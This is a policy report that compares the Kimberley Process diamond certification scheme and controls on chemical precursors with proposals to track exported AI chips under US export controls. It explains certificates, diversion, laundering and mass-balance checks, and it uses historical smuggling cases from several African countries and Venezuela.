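# What Certification Regimes for Diamonds and Precursor Chemicals Teach about AI Chip Tracking

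## What are these schemes, and why compare AI chips with diamonds and chemicals?

In a certification scheme, an authority vouches in writing for a good's origin or intended use, and other authorities refuse the good without that document. The best-known example is the Kimberley Process, under which governments have certified their exports of rough diamonds since 2003 to keep stones that fund rebel wars out of the legal trade. Other schemes cover precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs or chemical weapons. Most precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, so governments cannot simply ban them and instead try to find out who is buying them and why.

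The United States has a similar problem with AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China and several other countries, but some have reached barred buyers anyway. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Governments have spent decades trying to track diamonds and chemicals across borders, mostly with paper, and their experience helps show what a scheme for chips could achieve.

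### Promises about the past and about the future

A provenance certificate is a document stating where a good came from. When a dealer in Botswana ships a parcel of rough stones to Antwerp, for example, the Botswanan government attaches a certificate attesting that the parcel holds no conflict diamonds, meaning rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against legitimate governments. Traders make their own version of this promise on invoices. In the wording given in the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, the seller declares that the stones come "from legitimate sources not involved in funding conflict", based on personal knowledge or the supplier's written guarantee. The facts behind such a promise are already settled when it is signed, but the signer may never have seen them and may only be passing on the previous owner's word.

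An end-use certificate is a buyer's or importing government's written promise about who will use a good and for what. In the arms trade, according to *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), it identifies at least the goods, the destination country and the user, and may add assurances about use and resale. A chemical buyer can make a similar promise. For example, a textile firm that orders thiodiglycol, a solvent for dyes and inks that can also be used to make mustard gas, might sign a statement that it will use the whole consignment at its own plant and will not re-export any.

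Nobody can check that statement when it is signed, because it concerns what the firm will do later. The exporting government can only assess the buyer beforehand and check again afterwards. Follow-up checks were not a standard requirement when Bromley and Griffiths compared the guidelines of the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. All three recommended that, where appropriate, the buyer promise to keep to the declared use. Only the Wassenaar list included the buyer's agreement to on-site checks, as an optional item.

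Controls on AI chips rely almost entirely on promises about future use. It is clear who designed an Nvidia processor, but not who will be running it in a year.

### How goods escape a control

Diversion is the transfer of a good from a lawful channel to a barred user, use or place. A paint manufacturer that buys solvent with the right papers and then sells it to a drug laboratory has diverted it. Varisco, Brockmann and Robin (2020) point out in *Post-Shipment Control Measures* that military equipment can be diverted at any stage, from the factory to long after delivery to an authorised buyer. The Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project based in Geneva, adds the condition that a state must have lost control of the goods. Under that condition, a government's decision to knowingly supply an illicit user is a policy choice, however bad, and not diversion. By the same reasoning, an AI chip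 that goes to China under a US licence and stays with the buyer named in the licence has not been diverted.

Leakage is the share of a controlled trade that escapes the control by any route. If a country's miners dig 100,000 carats of diamonds in a year and 15,000 carats leave the country without a certificate, leakage is 15 per cent. Some of those stones may have gone straight from the pit to a smuggler without entering a lawful channel, so leakage can be high even when diversion from lawful channels is low. Leakage is also hard to measure because smugglers do not report their shipments.

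Laundering means giving illicit goods genuine papers so that they can enter the legal trade. A smuggler might carry diamonds from a rebel-held mine into a neighbouring country and sell them to a licensed dealer, who declares them as local production and obtains a real certificate. A customs officer in Antwerp who examines the certificate will find nothing wrong, because the seal and signature are authentic and only the stated origin is false.

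Substitution means replacing a controlled good with an uncontrolled one that serves the same purpose. A drug maker who can no longer buy a listed chemical may switch to a similar one that isn't on any list yet. The scheme's own records don't show the switch. Every certificate remains accurate, and sales of the listed chemical may even fall.

Mass balance is a way of finding such losses, at least where the good is one that officials count. An inspector checks that

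opening stock + production + imports = exports + use + closing stock

and investigates any gap. Say a chemical plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of a precursor, makes none and imports 100. It exports 10, reports using 85 in its own products and has 15 left in December. The left side comes to 120 tonnes and the right side to 110, so the plant has 10 tonnes to explain. The cause may be spillage or a bad scale, or somebody may have sold 10 tonnes off the books. The sum cannot tell these apart. Nor will it catch a manager who sells 10 tonnes and adds 10 to the figure for use.

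### What an AI chip is and who handles it

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, and the ones at issue here are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Both consist largely of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, which suits the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a type of chip first sold mainly for video games. Nvidia's *Business*, a chapter of the company's annual filing, describes systems in which hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as a single giant computer. Large customers therefore buy whole servers and racks. One recent Nvidia system joins 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors in a liquid-cooled unit.

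Companies in several countries help make each AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American. Most of the factories are outside the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers, then packages each logic chip beside stacks of fast memory on a common base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists TSMC and two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, as the suppliers of these essential parts.

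The processor then goes to a company that builds it into a server, and often on through a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these transactions creates an opportunity for smuggling, and that manufacture abroad makes it much harder for US law enforcement to detect a diversion or intervene. Even Nvidia, which designs such processors, can only estimate where some of its goods end up. Its *Segment Information* separates direct customers, such as server makers and distributors, from the indirect customers who buy through them. For fiscal year 2026, Nvidia attributed 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe.

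The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, gives the official reason for restricting these exports in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It argues that large amounts of computing power let a state train and run models that support weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the wider purpose of limiting what Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, military and civilian alike. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, likewise stresses states' interest in keeping a technological lead. The difference matters for judging results, because a smuggled chip used to recommend products to online shoppers does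 little harm if the aim is security, but some if the aim is economic. The BIS rule is closer to the security argument here, since it exempts commercial recommender systems from its new limits on remote access.

### The controls in outline

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular recipient. The exporter applies before shipping, names the end user and supplies written assurances, and officials approve or refuse. Whether a seller of AI chips needs a licence depends on the destination and on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covers any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. In November 2026 BIS extended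 the requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, though buyers with a US parent can be exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

Officials reviewing an export license application expect to refuse it under a presumption of denial, but weigh it on its merits under case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter certifies several points. Shipments of the product to China and Macau must be at most half of what US customers receive. The recipient must screen its own customers so that no barred party uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must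 test samples before export. BIS can check the laboratory's report against the chips, but the exporter must also vouch for the conduct of a foreign buyer it does not control.

The last step, which doesn't always happen, is a visit by BIS officers. They carry out pre-licence checks to establish that a buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications, in which they go to the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there and in proper use. Based on the officer's findings, the result is rated favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Unverified means that the officer could not finish, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification,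 or roughly one in 10,000. Those exports include goods of every sort, most of them far less sensitive than an AI chip, so the rate is a poor guide to how often officers check on chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates checking a chip's location from checking its user and its use. A visiting inspector can count the processors in a room, but needs other evidence to learn who is renting time on them from another country, and for what.

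### Why compare them, and how far

In all three trades, sellers lose track of the goods. The Christian Science Monitor's *Policing 'blood' diamonds* follows rough stones from mines in Botswana and pits in Congo, through several middlemen in different countries, to the cutting centres of New York, Antwerp and Tel Aviv. By the time the stones reach a shop, nobody can tell by looking which of them financed a war. A drum of solvent may pass between brokers who never open it, and an AI chip may have had four owners before anyone switches it on. Governments that want to control these trades have no officials at most of the sales, so they rely on documents, which people have a reason to falsify because the goods are valuable.

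Differences between the goods limit the comparison. A diamond leaves the Kimberley scheme when a cutter polishes it, and a precursor is used up in a reaction. A chip works for years, so officials have many chances to look for it. But a barred user can rent the chip's computing power over a network without the chip leaving its licensed location. The November 2026 rule therefore also requires a licence when an exporter knows that a foreign data centre will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Diamonds and solvents cannot be used remotely, so the older schemes offer no precedent for controlling this kind of access.

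The schemes also have different aims, so leakage of 10 per cent could be a respectable result for one and a disaster for another. The Kimberley Process exists to cut off rebel finance, so a miner who smuggles a stone to dodge an export tax breaks the rules without necessarily defeating that purpose. Controls on drug precursors are meant to make drugs scarcer or harder to produce, and they can do some good even if they miss a great deal. Controls on weapon precursors have much less room for error, since one diverted consignment may be enough for an attack. US chip controls are meant to deny computing power to a rival, so the total matters more than any single shipment. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which amounts to one or two leading AI supercomputers. BIS is also willing to license some sales to China, so the aim is not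 to keep out every chip.

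## How does the Kimberley Process certificate work?

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo financed their wars with diamonds. ODI (2005), a development think tank in London, links this to the alluvial fields the rebels held, where rivers have scattered the stones over wide areas, often a few inches or feet below the surface. Anyone with a shovel can dig there, and governments have always found such fields hard to control. In Botswana, Canada and Russia, by contrast, diamonds lie in deep volcanic pipes, which take a large company to mine.

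The UN Security Council embargoed uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and from Sierra Leone in 2000, but customs officers in other countries could not recognise the stones. In December 2000 the General Assembly, in Resolution 55/56, called for a simple international certification scheme based mainly on national schemes and agreed minimum standards. By then governments, diamond companies and campaign groups had begun to meet, first in the South African town of Kimberley. According to IMPACT (2018), a Canadian non-profit, they negotiated for 30 months, and the scheme took effect on 1 January 2003. Joining is voluntary, but members undertake to pass laws that meet the minimum standards. The scheme has no courts or police of its own, so smuggling is an offence under those national laws.

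### From the pit to the export office

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone buys 500 carats of rough stones from small-scale diggers. The dealer plans to sell them in Antwerp, and they will then go to a polishing workshop in Surat, in western India. The core document of the Kimberley Process (2017) sets out a plan for the start of this journey. The government licenses each digger and records the digger's name, address, nationality and permitted area. It also licenses the dealer, who records purchases and sales daily, with the clients' names and licence numbers, and keeps the records for five years. Cash purchases go through banks. If all this were done, an official could trace the 500 carats back to the people who dug them.

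Those steps are only recommendations, however. Each member must have internal controls "designed to eliminate" conflict diamonds from its trade, but largely chooses the controls itself. A 2013 amendment, in effect since 2015, made several recommendations mandatory, including electronic records of shipments and a declaration from every exporter that the stones are not conflict diamonds. Licensing of mines and diggers stayed voluntary, and the amendment softened the wording on it from "should" to "are encouraged to". The scheme's rules are therefore weakest at the mine, where a smuggler can most easily slip an illicit stone into a lawful parcel, and strictest at the border.

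The dealer takes the parcel to the exporting authority, the government office that handles rough diamond exports. The stones go into a tamper-resistant container, and the office validates a certificate that travels in or on it. The certificate lists a unique number with the country's two-letter code, the dates of issue and expiry, the names of the exporter and importer, and the number, weight and dollar value of the parcels. It also includes a fixed statement that the stones were handled in compliance with the scheme. Because all 500 carats come from one country, the certificate lists Sierra Leone as the country of origin, but it does not list a mine or district.

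Each member designs its own certificate within these minimum requirements and must tell the other members about its features. The World Diamond Council, the diamond industry's representative in the scheme, attributes the differences between certificates to Resolution 55/56, which was deliberately vague and prescribed no common format (*WDC Newsletter 43*).

The certificate describes a shipment as a whole, not its individual stones. The core document defines a parcel as diamonds that are packed together and "not individualised", so there are no records of individual stones that could be used to detect laundering.

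### Antwerp and Surat

In Antwerp, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002) allows the stones to enter only with a validated certificate that clearly identifies the consignment, and only in a tamper-resistant container with unbroken seals. The container and certificate must go together, without delay, to a designated authority for verification. The core document also recommends that officials open the container and check its contents against the certificate.

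The importing authority then sends the exporting authority a confirmation of receipt, which gives at least the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the details of both traders. With this confirmation, the exporting authority can detect losses and forgeries that the certificate alone would not reveal. If only 450 carats arrive, officials in Sierra Leone can see that 50 went missing on the way. If a smuggler presents a forged certificate, they receive a confirmation for a number they never issued, although they will notice only if they compare it with their own records. Countries that the parcel only passes through do not have to check anything, as long as it leaves unopened.

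The Antwerp buyer sorts the stones by size and quality and combines some of them with stones from Botswana to fill an order from Surat. An EU authority issues a new certificate for the journey to India. Under the core document, this is now a parcel of mixed origin, so the certificate need not name any country of origin. US rules call for asterisks in that field. The certificate shows the importer in Surat that the stones were last exported from the EU, but not that some were mined in Sierra Leone. The EU authority is in effect vouching for the paperwork of earlier authorities. Since March 2025, as part of its sanctions on Russian diamonds, the EU has required a list of all the mining countries for mixed parcels of rough diamonds entering its territory. This suggests traders can keep track of origins when a large market requires it.

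### Polished stones and the System of Warranties

The certificate no longer applies once a workshop in Surat polishes the stone, because the scheme covers only rough diamonds, meaning those that are unworked or simply sawn, cleaved or bruted (ground into a roughly round shape). If a mining country polishes its diamonds at home, it can export stones that never had a certificate.

The industry covers polished stones with the invoice promise quoted in the previous section. The World Diamond Council devised this arrangement in 2002 and describes it in its *System of Warranties*. Professional sellers of rough diamonds, polished diamonds and diamond jewellery repeat the promise at every sale. An assurance given in Sierra Leone can therefore reach a jeweller, but a false assurance passes down the chain just as easily.

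In 2021 the Council launched a revised statement, which also covers human and labour rights, money laundering and corruption. To use it, a company registers with the Council and completes an online self-assessment questionnaire, according to *WDC Deadline Looms for Diamond Industry to Adopt Revised Warranties*, a notice from India's gem and jewellery export council (GJEPC). The old wording was accepted for three more years in sales of rough diamonds and for five in all other sales. The five-year period ended on 21 September 2026, and only the revised statement is accepted from that date, according to Nkomfe (2026) in *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*.

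The core document anticipated a stricter system, in which independent auditors would verify individual companies and the industry would set its own penalties. A company's self-assessment questionnaire is weaker evidence than an audit. However, the warranty now covers much more than the government certificate, which does not address labour rights or bribery.

### Trade among members, and the figures it produces

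Members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members. This rule gives the scheme much of its force because the trade is so concentrated. India does more than 90 per cent of the world's cutting and polishing, according to *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, worth around $11 billion. A mining country outside the scheme would lose lawful access to nearly all the workshops that could use its stones.

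Members also publish the weight and value of their exports and imports every quarter, and of their production every half-year. They report how many certificates they validated for export and how many shipments arrived with one. The World Diamond Council's *Revealing the dark side of the moon* explains that a division of the US Census Bureau, which already compiled the American figures, took on the job of handling these data. The Working Group on Statistics, a committee of members, looks for anomalies in the data.

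This is a partial form of mass balance. Suppose that a country reports mining 100,000 carats in a year, importing none and exporting 140,000. The extra 40,000 may have come over the border from a neighbour's rebel-held fields, or dealers may have sold stones they had stored for years. The core document's list of statistics includes neither stocks nor the rough that local workshops polish, so the published figures can show that a discrepancy needs investigating but not what caused it. Comparing one country's reported exports with another's reported imports is a second way to find gaps, and it does not depend on stocks.

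### Who checks the checkers

For most of its history the Kimberley Process had no permanent office or staff, and members took turns running it. In 2024 it announced a permanent secretariat in Botswana, which does administrative work (Kimberley Process 2024). National authorities, not international inspectors, check mines and export offices, and other members review those authorities' work.

Campaign groups had warned that the scheme would be weak without compulsory monitoring, according to *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK. Governments, industry and campaigners settled on voluntary peer review, reasoning that any country under suspicion would ask for a visit to clear its name. Members have since revised the system twice. The World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* sets out the current rules, under which members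 submit an annual report by 31 March of the following year and receive periodic review visits. If there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, the plenary (the annual meeting of all members) can also decide on a review mission. The country under review must consent to the mission and agree to the team's size and terms of reference. The report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website.

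In practice, review visits are rare. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without one and that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. The coalition, a group of non-governmental organisations, is a long-standing critic, but official figures from the latest plenary are consistent with its complaint. The monitoring working group finalised six review reports in 2026 for 60 members. If that is a typical year, a member can expect a review about once a decade. Members also submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, six fewer than one per member.

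The coalition and the World Diamond Council take part in discussions as observers, but only governments make decisions. Decisions require consensus, and if governments cannot reach it, the core document provides only for consultations led by the chair. A Committee on Participation and Chairmanship examines applications to join and gives advice when a member fails to meet the requirements.

The main sanction is suspension, which members have added through separate decisions. The core document does not mention it, but provides for questions, review missions and dialogue. When rebels seized power in the Central African Republic in 2013, the chair first called for enhanced vigilance and then circulated a decision to suspend the country. A notice by Nhlapo (2013), the South African ambassador who chaired the scheme that year, lists 19 supporters, among them the United States, Russia and Ukraine.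 JCK reported that nobody objected. The country lost the right to export its diamonds to members, who made up nearly the whole lawful market. The case was politically easy because the violence came from a rebel group that no member had much reason to defend. If a government had allies among the members, one objection could be enough to prevent its suspension.

### Which diamonds count as conflict diamonds

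The core document's definition of conflict diamonds, which is tied to the relevant UN resolutions, covers only diamonds that fund rebel movements and their allies. It therefore excludes violence by a government's own forces, as when Zimbabwean security forces killed diggers at the Marange fields in 2008. It also excludes diamond revenues that a government spends on a war against another state. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *RJC Standards Guidance* (2013) cautions that a sale can comply with the scheme and still be illegal if one of the parties is under sanctions. Similarly, Russian rough diamonds can now have a valid Kimberley certificate and still be banned in the EU.

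Members tried to widen the definition in 2019 and 2022 and came close again at the Dubai plenary in November 2025. The proposed wording, which African governments had agreed to and the World Diamond Council supported, would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state actors (JCK, *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”*, 2025). It would also have recognised mining communities as people the scheme should protect. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine voted against it because it left out state actors. The chair said 30 countries had endorsed it.

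The EU gave its reasons in *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. It argued that rough diamonds should never fund conflict of any kind, and that Russia, which mines around a third of the world's diamonds, was using them to pay for its war against Ukraine. The civil society coalition also wanted the rules to cover state actors, but for a different reason. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told JCK that leaving out abuses by governments would lower standards by treating some people's violence as permissible. Communities near the mines often have more to fear from the police or the army than from rebels.

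The African Diamond Producers Association, which speaks for the producing governments, replied that including state forces would infringe members' sovereignty. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) adds its other objections, that the change would go beyond the scheme's remit, politicise it and divide the members. The association's director, Ellah Muchemwa, also made a practical argument for accepting the narrower text, pointing out that there are far fewer rebel movements than when the scheme began, so the old definition now covers little. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, objected to the term "state actors" and preferred the UN's language of non-state armed groups.

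The two sides largely agreed on what to add for non-state groups but disagreed about whether to accept that addition without the rest. Hans Merket, a researcher and coalition member, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. But a clause on state violence would be hard to use. As the coalition itself pointed out, the scheme has no working procedure for deciding that particular diamonds are conflict diamonds, and any such decision would now meet a veto. An accused government could block a finding against itself. A clause on militias would probably have had more practical effect, because governments are often glad to act against armed groups they don't control. This favors the narrower text, though it would have done nothing for miners facing violence from their own country's army.

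Members met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under India's chairmanship. On the first day, the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for "a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. Members did not agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* quotes the coalition's closing assessment that they could not agree even to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war.

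The plenary made more progress on administrative matters. According to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), the scheme now has 60 participants covering 86 countries, with the EU and its members counted as one, and 51 participants attended. They adopted four decisions. Two set the secretariat's funding mechanism for 2027 to 2029 and its budget for 2027. Another settles who leads when there is no vice-chair, which became a problem in Dubai when members left without choosing a chair for the following year. The fourth makes Armenia vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. India's commerce secretary also proposed a gradual, voluntary move to digital certificates. Ghana takes the chair in 2027, and VanderLinden said that the World Diamond Council would ask it to take up the definition again.

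## How did illicit diamonds get past the certificate?

In the best-documented cases, a government issued the smugglers a real certificate. In 2004 the campaign groups Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada (now IMPACT) studied the controls of seven members and found that Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had good controls at the point of export. According to Other Facets (2005), Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter, there were almost no controls one or two transactions earlier. *The Key to Kimberley*, the 2004 study, attributes the weak controls to the alluvial fields and the poverty around them.

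### Five million carats from Brazzaville

The Republic of Congo mines very few diamonds, yet in 2003, the scheme's first year, it exported about 5 million carats. It lies across the Congo River from the DRC, which is much larger and rich in diamonds. The Republic of Congo agreed to a review mission, which visited its capital, Brazzaville, from 31 May to 4 June 2004. Experts from governments, industry and campaign groups compared the country's exports with what it could plausibly mine (Global Witness, *Kimberley Process gets some teeth*, 2004).

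An earlier issue of the newsletter, Other Facets (2004), gives the figures needed for a mass balance. The country had an estimated capacity of 55,000 carats a year, and it reported no imports. Nobody published a figure for local use, but setting it at zero gives the government the benefit of the doubt. In carats, the sum is

opening stock + 55,000 + 0 = 5,000,000 + 0 + closing stock

To account for the exports, dealers would have had to run down their stocks by 4,945,000 carats in one year, about as much as 90 years of mining at full capacity would produce. Unless they held stocks that large, roughly 99 per cent of the exports must have come from outside the country.

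The government told the mission that all its diamonds were mined in the country, mainly in the Likouala region. The team chartered an aircraft and spent several hours trying to verify this, but found no mining there. Shortly after the visit, the mining minister, Philippe Mvouo, told reporters that people were smuggling diamonds in and that neither his government nor its neighbours could control it (Robinson, 2004, *Congo Confirms Cannot Stop Illegal Diamond Trafficking*).

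The mission's confidential report reached the Associated Press. Mail & Guardian's *Report blames DRC for diamond smuggling* (2004) quotes it at length, although the article mistakenly calls the Republic of Congo the DRC throughout. The investigators concluded that almost all the diamonds the Republic of Congo exported had entered the country without official documentation. Victor Kasongo, head of the DRC's diamond regulator, said smugglers crossed the river because taxes were lower and export controls laxer on the other side.

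On 9 July 2004 the scheme's chair, Tim Martin of Canada, removed the Republic of Congo from the list of participants. The DRC's official diamond exports rose by 30 per cent between 10 and 30 July. That fits the theory that its stones had been leaving through Brazzaville, although three weeks is a short period and diamond prices were also rising that year. Some of the trade continued outside the scheme. Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs records of $156 million in rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Lebanon had also lost its place in the scheme in 2004, so trade between the two countries did not break the scheme's rules.

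The country rejoined in 2007, after experts visited again and reported progress. Later figures support the estimate that had counted against it. The U.S. Geological Survey lists its 2012 diamond output as 51,588 carats, close to the 55,000 that the investigators had thought possible.

The outcome also depended on which country was chair. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* credits Canada, then the chair, with the decision to send the mission and act on its findings, and warns that later chairs might be less aggressive.

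### Why the sum misses smaller frauds

The Republic of Congo's fraud was easy to prove because its lawful output was so small. The table below compares the hypothetical effect of smugglers adding 100,000 carats to the exports of each of two countries, one with the Republic of Congo's capacity and one that mines 30 million carats a year.

| | Small producer | Large producer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful output (carats) | 55,000 | 30,000,000 |
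| Smuggled stones added | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total exports | 155,000 | 30,100,000 |
| Exports as a share of lawful output | 282% | 100.3% |
| Effect of a 10 per cent error in estimated output | 5,500 | 3,000,000 |

Nobody can measure the output of thousands of scattered pits exactly. If the estimate may be wrong by 10 per cent, the smuggled stones stand out in the small country, but in the large one the possible error is 30 times the size of the fraud. Changes in dealers' stocks add more uncertainty. The test therefore finds illicit stones only when they exceed the combined errors in the other figures, so a careful smuggler can avoid detection by moving them through a big producer.

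Two other problems make the sum less reliable. The first is that smuggling in opposite directions cancels out, so a country that loses 2 million carats across one border and gains 2 million across another appears to be in balance. Global Witness described stones being smuggled both into and out of the DRC, with little known about where its exported diamonds came from or even whether they had been mined there. The second problem is how governments count production. If officials add up what licensed dealers buy from diggers, they record laundered stones as local output, and the sum still balances. In Brazzaville, the investigators did not have to rely on the government's count because they had an independent estimate of capacity.

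Comparing one country's exports with another's imports also worked badly in the early years. US Customs required importers to name a country of origin even for mixed parcels from Europe. According to the newsletter Other Facets, importers wrote down "best guesses", often South Africa. American records showed far more South African diamonds arriving than South Africa recorded as leaving, and fewer European ones than the EU had sent. These gaps came from how importers filled in the forms, but a real theft of the same size would have produced the same gap in the records. The newsletter estimated that the United States could have fixed the problem by recording fewer than 12,000 extra numbers a year from the certificates.

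### Côte d'Ivoire and its neighbours

From 2002, rebels held the north of Côte d'Ivoire, including the diamond fields around Séguéla. In December 2005 the UN Security Council banned exports of Ivorian rough diamonds. Since no country could lawfully certify them, sellers had to pass them off as another country's.

The Security Council's investigators, the Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire, travelled to the area and could follow a trail across borders. Their *Report of the Group of Experts* (2006) gives the standard of proof as authenticated documents or, failing those, at least two credible and independent sources. They concluded that Ivorian stones were passing through Ghana and Mali before reaching international markets. Mali was not yet a member of the Kimberley Process, but Ghana was, and Mail & Guardian's *Diamonds go underground* (2006) reports that smuggled stones were receiving conflict-free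 certificates there. A Kimberley Process team had visited Ghana in 2005 and had still not finished its report.

A second UN report followed within months. According to Aboa (2006), it identified Malian buyers in Séguéla and described "intensive mining" seen from the air in November. Aboa also wrote that Ghana risked suspension. Members let Ghana keep trading while it tightened its controls under outside supervision. The experts had also asked trading centres to hire specialists who could spot suspicious shipments, because stones from Séguéla would eventually pass through one of them.

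The smugglers changed their route. By the time of a later UN report, the main buyer in Séguéla was a Malian, Sekou Niangadou. According to IOL's *Ex-rebel profits from banned diamond trade*, he told the UN experts that he sent the stones to Guinea and Liberia, both members of the scheme, and obtained certificates of origin there. National Jeweler's *Ivory Coast officer violating embargo* adds that the experts saw strong evidence that the diamond money supported Ivory Coast's Republican Guard and possibly paid for weapons.

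In November 2013, the Kimberley Process plenary recognised that Côte d'Ivoire met its minimum requirements. The UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2014) acknowledged the administrative effort but found that the authorities had made no progress against smuggling since 2006, and that diamonds were still financing former rebel commanders in Séguéla. The Security Council sided with the plenary and voted unanimously in April 2014 to end the embargo on Ivorian diamonds (Associated Press, *UN lifts ban on diamond imports from Ivory Coast*, 2014).

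Kimberley Process members checked whether the country had the laws, offices and procedures that the scheme demands, while the UN experts investigated where the stones and the money went. A country can meet the scheme's requirements while its diamonds are still being smuggled. A year later, another experts' report (UN Security Council, 2015) found that diamond smuggling from Séguéla continued under a former commander, Issiaka Ouattara, and that mining and smuggling allowed him to keep 500 armed men under his exclusive command.

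Still, the case for lifting the embargo was reasonable. Eight years of it had not stopped the trade, and a legal channel at least gave honest dealers somewhere to sell. The embargo also couldn't have worked alone while export offices in neighbouring countries were willing to certify the stones.

### Venezuela stops exporting on paper

Venezuela's production and export figures were also odd. *Diamante*, a review by the Brazilian mining agency DNPM that draws on Kimberley Process data, lists Venezuelan output of 38,642 carats in one year and 9,510 in the next. It lists exports of only 324 carats in the first year, so more than 38,000 carats were either still with dealers or leaving the country without papers. In the second year, exports exactly equal production. Small miners and dealers rarely export everything mined in a year, so one figure may have been copied from the other.

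Venezuela's official diamond exports stopped in 2005, but mining continued. Investigators sent by Partnership Africa Canada reported that dealers were taking the stones across the borders to Guyana and Brazil. Guyana was mining several hundred thousand carats a year, enough to hide an inflow matching Venezuela's official figures. Other Facets lists Venezuela among the countries that had not agreed to a review visit under the certification scheme by early 2005, and among those that ignored a questionnaire from its statistics working group.

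Checking certificates could not have exposed this leak, because there were no Venezuelan certificates to check. The sanction was also mild. In 2008 Venezuela agreed to stop trading in rough diamonds while remaining a member in name, but it gave up very little because it had no declared exports. It returned to full participation in 2016.

### Marange, where the state was the problem

Tens of thousands of diggers rushed to the Marange fields in eastern Zimbabwe after a discovery there in 2006. In late 2008 the army drove them out. Human Rights Watch reported that more than 200 people were killed and that soldiers then ran their own digging syndicates with forced labour. Many stones crossed into Mozambique, which was outside the scheme, and buyers in the border town of Manica paid cash for them.

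Campaign groups and journalists exposed the killings, and a Kimberley Process review mission went to Zimbabwe in mid-2009. It found smuggling and violence by the security forces, and recommended suspension. Members instead adopted a joint work plan in November 2009 that allowed exports of Marange stones only with the approval of a monitor, Abbey Chikane of South Africa. In 2010 he judged that the mines met the minimum requirements, and two supervised sales followed. Members then argued for more than a year over further exports, until their November 2011 plenary allowed them from approved mines. Global Witness, which had helped found the scheme, left the following month.

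Marange had two separate problems, ordinary smuggling and violence. The work plan gave members some leverage over the smuggling of stones into Mozambique because Zimbabwe wanted access to the legal market. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds did not cover the violence, so a certificate for Marange stones would have been accurate. Members could withhold approval only by citing failures in internal controls, and once Zimbabwe had fixed enough of these, the case against exports became hard to sustain.

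### A partial ban in the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic received the scheme's first review mission in 2003. Other Facets reported a positive outcome and an overhaul of the country's internal controls. Those controls were of little use when rebels took over the country in 2013, which led to its suspension from the scheme. Armed groups on both sides of the war that followed made money from the mines.

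UN experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth about $24 million, since the suspension. The western fields lie close to Cameroon, which joined the scheme in 2012. Partnership Africa Canada's investigators described in 2016 how traders used Cameroon's weak controls to bring in Central African stones. But Cameroon mined only a few thousand carats a year, so it could not have certified 140,000 without showing the same sort of gap between production and exports as Brazzaville. Much of the flow must have gone through other countries or travelled without papers.

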